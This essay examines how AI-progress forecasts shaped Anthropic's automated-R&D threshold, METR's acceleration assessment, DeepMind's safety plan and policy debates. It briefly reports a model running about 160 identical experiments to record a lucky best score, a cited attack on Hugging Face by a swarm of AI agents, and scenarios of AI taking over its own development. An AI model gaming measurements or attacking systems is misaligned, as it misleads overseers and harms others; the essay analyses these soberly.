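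For Claude Mythos Preview, the slope had risen, but Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The most direct, in its view, was that the people who made the relevant advances said in interviews that the AI models available at the time had given them little help. Anthropic declined to publish what the advances were, though it gave external reviewers more detail, so other readers cannot check this claim. The interviews also relied on people to judge how much credit they deserved for their own work.

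Anthropic also argued that the slope doesn't measure the new model's effect on research. Any AI help in building Claude Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and its own effect would only show up in its successors. This is correct, but it applies to every release. A slope ratio can only show that an older model had probably crossed the threshold, never that the newest one has, even though Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early.

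The third argument was that productivity had not risen enough to double overall progress. Technical staff estimated how much more they got done with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Even if the number is right, researchers who work four times as fast still have to wait for the compute to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it saw.

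If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by only about 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought a fourfold gain would speed it up by about 1.75 times, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. With that exponent, productivity would have to rise between five- and sixfold to double the pace of progress. The exponent therefore matters more than the survey result, and Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its own figure.

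Finally, staff had made several early claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

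The main reason for the finding was that the model, which Anthropic had been using every day, did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, particularly senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgment based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. In a separate survey, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

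The card illustrates the judgment with examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model wrote a tutorial in which the user kept finding errors, even after asking it twice to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments with identical code in search of a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. These are convincing examples of bad research habits but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a company can get a lot of good work out of an assistant that needs supervision.

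The slope ratio was therefore one input to a finding that rested mainly on staff judgment. Anthropic found that the model was below the threshold even though the ratio might have been as high as 4.3, but with "less confidence than for any prior model". It would have reached the same conclusion more confidently had the ratio been 1. The company seems to have looked harder for an explanation and expressed more doubt because of the measure. Anthropic restricted access to the model mainly because of its hacking abilities, so the ratio did not determine the release either. The company stated that its scaling policy had not required the restriction.

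### The measure in later system cards

Nine days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In the new model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line to eight earlier record-setting models, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the old trend. The April jump therefore looked more like a single unusual model than a new rate of progress. But Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because it had not set a record. This method shows a jump immediately, but it can't show a return to the old trend until another model beats the record.

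Anthropic also changed the set of tests. The same consultant, who by then worked on Epoch AI's index, wrote a follow-up called *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. It quotes the next card as using 11 evaluations for the new model's score, compared with 25 for previous launches. If errors on different tests are independent, an estimate from 11 tests has a standard error about 50% larger than one from 25. More importantly, all the scores on the chart had moved slightly, and a trend is hard to follow if its past values change with every release.

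Two later cards gave estimates of the acceleration below 1.86, the lowest slope ratio in the April card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites figures of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and about 1.7 times from the card for a smaller Haiku model. Though lower, these estimates are stronger evidence of a lasting change, because Anthropic had more models to include after the breakpoint.

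### Epoch AI's new method and the problem of scale

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the method that Anthropic had based its index on, to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and make models easier to compare directly (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new version calculates a range of plausible values for each model's ability, and Epoch AI reports the average with a 90% interval. The new version includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores close to 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how able the model is. It also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two.

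Anthropic copied the earlier version, so it would have to adopt these improvements separately. They would help the AECI, whose main weakness is uncertainty about the newest model, but they don't solve the problem of easy tests.

Perfect scores are also still a problem. In the formula, no finite ability produces a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats such scores as 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, this implies an ability 69 points above the test's difficulty. If Epoch AI had chosen 99%, the gap would be 46 points. A model's other scores pull the estimate back toward a sensible value, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticised the index for depending on this choice. The best models have the largest number of perfect scores, and their estimates determine the recent slope of the trend.

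A more fundamental objection concerns the scale. Epoch AI explains in its *FAQ* that a slope in ECI points has no meaning by itself, but that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. A ratio of slopes avoids the problem of arbitrary units, because doubling every score would double both slopes, but it can still mislead if the scale should be stretched more in some places than in others. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ECI's nearly straight line and METR's exponential growth in time horizons are essentially the same trend on different scales, and that neither really measures ability.

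For example, suppose a company's best ECI score rises from 120 to 130 in one year and to 140 in the next, while its time horizon goes from 1 hour to 4 and then 16. The slope ratio is 1 in points but 4 in hours, because the yearly gain went from 3 hours to 12. Someone would have to decide which scale measures progress in equal steps before they could tell whether progress had accelerated. The ECI has the practical advantage that its past trend is steady, and a bend in a line that has been straight for years at least needs an explanation. But a steady trend doesn't show that a 10-point gain is worth as much to AI research at 160 as it was at 130.

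A single score also doesn't show which abilities have improved. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index (2026)* splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (roughly, carrying out tasks independently) and older question-answering tests. On this index, models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge, but human experts still scored higher than models on fluid intelligence. If better recall of facts raises a model's AECI, the slope increases even if the model is no better at running experiments.

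### Did Anthropic cross the threshold in 2026?

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026, after gaining unusual access to Anthropic's data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

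METR's main estimate used the AECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. These models made it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that this argument would still be possible with public models alone.

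The estimate still depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything had changed. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of Anthropic increasing training compute faster than before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's explanation in April was different, but the two may be compatible, because METR thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. In later surveys, employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A 12-fold productivity gain speeds up progress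 about 1.6 times using the exponent implied by Anthropic's April estimate, or about 2.7 times using the one implied by Greenblatt's.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but thought that publishing what was driving the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible safety argument, and he acknowledged that the details are also valuable to Anthropic. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

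Whether this crosses the threshold depends on the policy's exact wording. An acceleration of 1.9 times is an increase of 0.9 over the earlier pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI by itself raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, slightly less than a doubling. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of METR's confidence interval and 1.4 at the bottom. But the policy mentions doubling only as an example of "dramatic acceleration", so 1.7 could be enough. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

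METR was more cautious in its published view of Anthropic's earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk is high.

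Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the public index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

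Anthropic again decided that the threshold for automated research did not apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly, citing METR's estimate. He thought Anthropic's risk assessments still came down to "vibes", in that staff collected a lot of data and then made a judgment. He nevertheless thought most of the resulting decisions were good. McCandlish had promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its policy. Anthropic released the new model without waiting for that analysis.

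## Forecasts in company strategy papers, policy advice and grantmaking

Staff use a safety framework to decide how to handle a model they already have. Companies and funders also have to choose research projects years before they know what models will be able to do, and they want governments to plan ahead too. They use forecasts openly in the documents they write for these purposes, so readers can check where each forecast came from and whether the conclusion depends on it.

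### Google DeepMind's plan for powerful AI by 2030

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its technical plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, based the plan on five assumptions:

- Developers will keep using today's basic methods.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
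- AI might speed up its own development.
- General ability will not make large, sudden jumps.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers safety measures for AI that would match or beat 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because such a system might exist by 2030, the paper concentrates on "anytime" safety methods, which the company can quickly add to its current way of training models. It leaves out more basic research that might make AI safer but could take many years.

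The table shows the main forecasts they cited on timing.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, median 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, median 2040 |
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Transformative AI | Median 2043 |
| Surveys of AI researchers, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2061, 2060 and 2047 |
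| Metaculus, October 2024 | AI passes a long version of the Turing test by 2029 | 80% |

Only forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, considered their event likely by 2030. An AI could pass that test by fooling two of three judges in two-hour interviews, a much lower bar than the plan's. Davidson's 2023 forecast also builds on Cotra's estimates, so the two aren't independent. The forecasts make 2030 plausible, with perhaps a one-in-seven chance, which is enough for a company that wants to be ready in case.

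The plan would probably still make sense without any of these forecasts. Shah and colleagues also cite a review of 95 old AI predictions, which found that experts contradicted one another and were no more accurate than anyone else. If nobody can predict when powerful AI will arrive, it makes sense to have methods ready now. A convincing forecast that it was at least 30 years away would have undermined the plan, because the slower research would then have had time to pay off.

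The plan relies more on compute trends for its assumption that today's methods will last. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. By comparison, mobile phone use only doubled each year during its fastest growth in the 1980s. The plan also cites a 2024 Epoch AI study (not the one Google DeepMind later commissioned) that concluded a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030.

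This is mainly evidence against the objection that progress will stall. A stall would damage the plan less than a switch to a very different way of building AI. If progress stalled, much of Google DeepMind's safety research would lose its relevance, but so would the risks it addresses. If developers switched, Shah and colleagues would have to rethink the plan from the start. The compute trend is only indirect evidence against a switch, in that developers have less reason to look for alternatives while scaling still improves their systems.

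### Why the plan needs smooth progress

Shah and colleagues define a jump relative to the compute, data and research effort that go into AI. Progress can be very fast in calendar time without violating their assumption, as long as those inputs grow just as fast. The company can then test each model, notice when an ability is approaching a dangerous level and prepare safeguards for the next one.

A study by David Owen of Epoch AI found that a model's average score on broad benchmarks could be predicted to within about 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. An error of 20 points is tolerable for planning a research programme, but a safety team that expected a score of 50% would have to prepare for anything from 30% to 70%.

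Scores on single tasks are harder to predict. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which one model did no better than guessing and the next answered more than 90% correctly. GPT-3 made this jump on a set of math word problems, and GPT-4 made it on a task designed to trick language models. Each used roughly ten or more times as much compute as the model before it, so tests at smaller intervals might have detected the ability when it was partly developed. The fourfold and sixfold testing intervals in the early safety frameworks were smaller than these increases in compute.

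Some jumps also come from the scoring method. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it will finish the whole task about 11% of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it will finish about 60% of the time. A score that counts only finished tasks would show a jump even though the model improved modestly on each step.

This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker also needs to finish the task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and add that researchers may find the smoother measure only after a jump has surprised them. Their plan can tolerate jumps that are small, rare or limited to one skill. But unlike the 2030 date, the assumption that general ability won't leap without warning is essential to the plan. If it could, the company would have to protect every model against abilities far beyond anything it had seen, which they consider too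 expensive to sustain.

They also considered what would happen if AI took over AI research. In a model they take from Ege Erdil and colleagues, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research:

dA/dt = k × A^(λ − β + 1)

Here *k* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. With *β* set to 1, each doubling would take about an eighth less time than the last at *r* = 1.2 and about an eighth more at *r* = 0.83.

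The estimate for chess programs, which have the best data, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't rule out a value of 1. The median estimates for four other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes predicted progress too fast, and holds the number of chips fixed, which makes it too slow. Shah and colleagues concluded only that runaway growth was plausible. Their plan therefore has AI take on more of the safety work, so that this work can keep up.

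### Anthropic's date for powerful AI and its 50 gigawatts

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on an AI action plan. Anthropic (2025) replied that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", based on "current research trajectories". The company used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work independently for days or weeks.

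Anthropic stated the forecast more confidently in its public summary of the advice than Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the summary, Anthropic cited his essay and wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027".

Most of Anthropic's requests don't depend on exactly when powerful AI arrives. The company wanted the government to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips and set security standards for AI labs. These measures would still make sense if powerful AI arrived in 2035, and a later date would mainly make them less urgent. The request for electricity depends more on a forecast because it specified an amount. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027, or about 4% of US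 grid capacity, according to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a forum summary.

Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, citing outside experts and the company's own research. Anthropic itself projected, in more detail, that it would need a 2-gigawatt data center to develop a single advanced model in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. It projected that all US developers together would need 20 to 25 gigawatts for training, equivalent to four or five companies of Anthropic's size. Serving users would take at least as much again, bringing the total to at least 40 to 50 gigawatts.

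Epoch AI's projections provide a rough check on Anthropic's forecast. In a study for Google DeepMind, Epoch projected that the power needed for the largest training run would grow 2.1-fold a year, reaching about 10 gigawatts in 2030. Working backward, that means about 1.1 gigawatts in 2027 and 2.3 in 2028, roughly half of what Anthropic expected. Either forecast would justify faster permits, since even 2 gigawatts is the output of a couple of large power stations. The difference between them matters more for deciding how much the country should build.

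The deadline also moved while the number stayed the same. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* says the sector needs at least 50 gigawatts "over the next several years". The first version was a target for new construction and the later ones were estimates of need, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, if someone had been recalculating the forecast, the total would probably have changed along with the date.

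Anthropic also supported its case by comparison with China, which had added 400 gigawatts of power capacity in a year. The South China Morning Post traces that figure to the Australian think tank Climate Energy Finance. Officials worried about China may have found this statistic about the past more persuasive than any projection.

After the White House published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's advice. But other groups had asked for similar things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* used forecasts of weaker forms of AGI as early as 2026 and a strong form in 2030 to argue for deregulating energy, construction and other physical industries. The administration also needed little persuading about energy. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy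 strength to secure American AI dominance* summed up the company's energy request with a Trump slogan, "build, baby, build". Strict export controls are a better test of Anthropic's influence because the government was less keen on them, and Anthropic was still calling them a crucial next step after the plan came out.

### Outside trends and company data in "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic's 2025 advice gave few details of how the company had reached its forecast. In June 2026 Anthropic published much more evidence in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how close AI was to building its own successors. The essay separates outside measurements from the company's own and includes most of the caveats in the table.

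| Finding | Source | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| The length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 months, up from every 7 | METR | The newest model was at the upper end of what METR could measure |
| AI went from reproducing about 20% of a set of published results to nearly all in 15 months | CORE-Bench, a public benchmark | Reproducing research is easier than doing original research |
| Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic | The records have gaps |
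| Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Anthropic | This almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Claude's suggested next step beat the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases, up from 51% five months earlier | Anthropic, with Claude as the judge | Anthropic chose cases in which the researcher had taken a detour |
| On one safety problem, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap, and two researchers closed 23% | Anthropic | The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models |

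The fifth finding is the closest to a measure of research judgment, but it has a serious caveat. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

The outside evidence can establish that models are improving quickly, but Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show whether AI is speeding up AI development. The main argument therefore depends on company data that outsiders couldn't check in June.

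The METR trend supports a narrower forecast, that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. Anthropic put the time horizon at 12 hours in March 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 460 hours by December 2027, or more than 11 working weeks. If it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier, it would reach 96 hours, or a little over two working weeks. The forecast would therefore still come true at the slower rate, but only late in the year.

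Anthropic's own examples are poor evidence of acceleration. They are time horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, which on its own would look like a slowdown. METR's longer series is better evidence, because a few hand-picked models can make a trend look faster or slower than it was.

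Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier AI development, and that it would expect to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The headline on *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) went further, describing the company as urging a global pause. The pace of progress matters to Anthropic's argument because countries took decades to build the inspection systems behind arms control treaties. Governments could develop a system for verifying a pause at that speed if AI that builds its successors were 30 years away, but not if it were two or even five years away.

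Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* soon called Anthropic's essay arguably the most important of that month's developments involving the company. This coverage shows that the warning drew attention, but not that it changed policy.

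### From a conditional pause to speed limits

In the same month, Amodei made a broader case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He pointed out that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions moved slowly. Anthropic also called for binding audits of the most capable models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

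By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, for which he cited accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, for which he cited METR's investigation. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast rests on the judgment of one person, who is well informed but has a stake in the outcome.

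Some of his proposals depend more on the acceleration than others do. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and the Hugging Face attack is a good reason for that however fast AI is improving. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, followed by an attempt at global coordination. Those limits are much harder to justify if progress hasn't sped up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast came out about two months after the essay, so it supports the argument but can't have prompted it.

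Amodei thought calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn much from current models, and that an extra year or two to study them might greatly reduce the risk. This part of his case depends on what models can do now, so it would hold even if nobody could forecast the next ones.

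In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although in June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

A speed limit would turn trend measurement into law more directly than a compute threshold does, and it would need a reliable way to measure speed. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. With a legal limit of 2, the choice of method could put the company well within the limit or far over it. Legislators would have to choose the method in advance, which would give companies a reason to do well or badly on particular tests.

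### How timelines reached the funders

Google DeepMind cited forecasts that Cotra and Davidson produced at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The foundation wanted to know how much to spend on AI risk and how soon, but it had started spending before it had their forecasts. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and in 2017 the foundation announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

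Cotra's 2020 report then estimated a 15% chance by 2036, the end of Karnofsky's 20 years. Davidson's 2021 study, which ignored the details of AI and looked at how often comparable research efforts had succeeded, estimated an 8% chance of a similar event by the same year. Both figures were close enough to the earlier guess of 10% to give the foundation little reason to reverse course. An estimate of 0.1% might have, so the studies were a real test of that guess, but the foundation's interest in AI predated them.

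Forecasts could have a larger effect on which projects the foundation chose. In 2020 Cotra estimated a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 16 years. By 2022 she estimated a 15% chance that it would arrive within eight. That update makes a grant to train students who will reach senior posts in 15 years look much worse, and a grant to write safety standards within two years look better.

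Davidson's 2023 model estimated a median of three years between AI that could do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy and AI that could do practically all of it. Effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in that time, or more than 21-fold a year, which is about twice the recent rate. If the model is right, a funder who waits for large economic effects before building expertise will have very little time left.

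Connecting either forecast to a particular grant is harder, although Muehlhauser's survey answer shows that timelines still matter to the foundation's strategy. The clearest sign of continuity is that Davidson now sits on the board of Epoch AI alongside Cotra.

The foundation spreads its view of timelines to think tanks through its grants, even when nobody there cites Cotra. A funder that expects powerful AI soon will support groups that prepare for it, and those groups will write about near-term AI. GovAI and Epoch AI may well have reached the same views on their own, but without the grants they would have had fewer people to write about them.

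### What "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" took from the trends

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's data to estimate that more compute and better algorithms each roughly tripled effective compute every year. Together they give about tenfold growth a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high schooler. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, helped by changes that would turn chatbots into agents, and called AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

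The compute trends supplied the amount of growth, but they don't show that the next 10,000-fold increase will improve AI as much as the last one did, or that one such increase would take AI from a high schooler's ability to an AI researcher's. The date also depends on the growth rate. If effective compute grew only about threefold a year, the same increase would take eight years and end in 2031. With that date, his call for much tighter security at AI labs would still be reasonable, but his case for a government-led AGI project would be less urgent.

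*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, tells the story of a fictional company whose AI takes over AI research. It assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year, almost exactly the rate in Epoch AI's later study for Google DeepMind. It also uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would become an expert programmer. The most dramatic events come later in the story and depend on estimates, based largely on judgment, of how much faster research would go once AI did most of it.

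The best-documented political reader of "AI 2027" is Vice President JD Vance, who said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the US could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He still raised this objection after reading a scenario written partly to address it, in which competition with China drives much of the plot.

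The influence on companies is harder to trace. Anthropic's June essay described three possible futures, and in one of them AI builds its own successors, as in *AI 2027*. The resemblance is weak evidence that the company drew on the scenario, because I.J. Good had described such a feedback loop in 1959 and Anthropic had its own data on the subject.

### When a forecast suits the forecaster

A forecast of rapid progress helps an AI company attract investors, supports its requests for power stations, and strengthens its case for export controls that hold back Chinese competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei backed chip restrictions even while calling for a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its 2026 warnings. Quartz had described an earlier Amodei essay as "a positioning statement" by a company in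 the race it was warning about. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers dismissed the September essay as marketing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

Defenders can reply that a company looking only for profit wouldn't ask for binding audits, outside evaluators in its offices and legal limits on how fast it may improve its products. This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings are only marketing, but a weaker one to the suspicion that a leading company wants rules that preserve its lead. Limits that apply to everyone burden the leader less, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's promises to act even if its rivals didn't are better evidence of sincerity. They include admitting the evaluators and paying for increases in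 consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers.

Anthropic also gave nearly opposite advice based on similar forecasts. In 2025 it cited rapid progress as a reason to build power plants faster, and in 2026 as a reason to slow AI down. These positions can be consistent, since a country might want plenty of computing power under its own control and still want to use it carefully. But the forecasts only gave the company a reason for urgency, and its other beliefs and interests determined what it asked for.

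An author who describes inconvenient forecasts fairly is less likely to have picked only the convenient ones. Shah and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add no more than 0.9% to US GDP over ten years, and William Nordhaus, who thought an economic explosion was at least a century away. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls and lists several possible causes, but says it included this scenario "for completeness" and considers it unlikely.

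## How accurate the forecasts proved and what their errors meant for users

A forecast can be right even if it suits the company that published it. Many forecasts made between 2020 and 2025 can now be checked. Compute trends have held up best, but by 2025 they had become a poor guide to the models that people using the trends cared about most.

### Fivefold growth and the exception of GPT-5

Epoch AI has kept its 2024 estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and has narrowed the 90% interval from 3.1–7.3 to 4–6. Heim and Koessler's advice to regulators and Google DeepMind's safety plan both used fourfold growth, the low end of the new interval, so neither was far off. But the old and new estimates agree partly because Epoch made both, and both cover the models released between 2020 and 2024.

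These rates describe the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, its flagship of August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better post-training, the further training that refines a model after its initial training on a huge stock of data (pre-training). Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In late 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training achieve about as much as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training did before.

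OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more high-quality training data and more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Competitors were also putting OpenAI under pressure, with Anthropic ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments took up more of it.

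In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At fivefold annual growth, the rate for the largest runs, compute would have grown 56-fold over the same period. Anyone who used that rate to forecast the training compute of the best models would have overestimated it by a factor of almost 20.

Extrapolating from earlier GPT models could also have misled a legislator. According to Transformer, each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, ten times the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws. If GPT-5 actually used less than GPT-4.5's estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it was below the threshold.

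Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Checking that prediction requires a good estimate of GPT-6's compute, and such estimates have become hard to make. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to assume a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips and a training run of 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days. Both extremes are unlikely, but they differ by almost a factor of five, or nearly a year of growth at the usual rate.

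The gap between the trend and the known models has widened. By July 2026, the trend implied a training run about eight times as large as Grok 4's, which is still the largest on Epoch AI's list. The gap could reflect slower growth or greater secrecy, and this series can't distinguish between them.

### One chart, three doubling times

METR's time horizon measure avoids the disclosure problem and has reached a wider audience. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart, and OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the highest score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* says the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, considered the measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Anthropic relied on the measure in its June 2026 essay about AI that builds itself.

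Anyone who extends the chart has to decide where the trend begins. In January, METR (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on which models it included. The table uses each one to project the time horizon one year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with an estimated 50% time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2026 |
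|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

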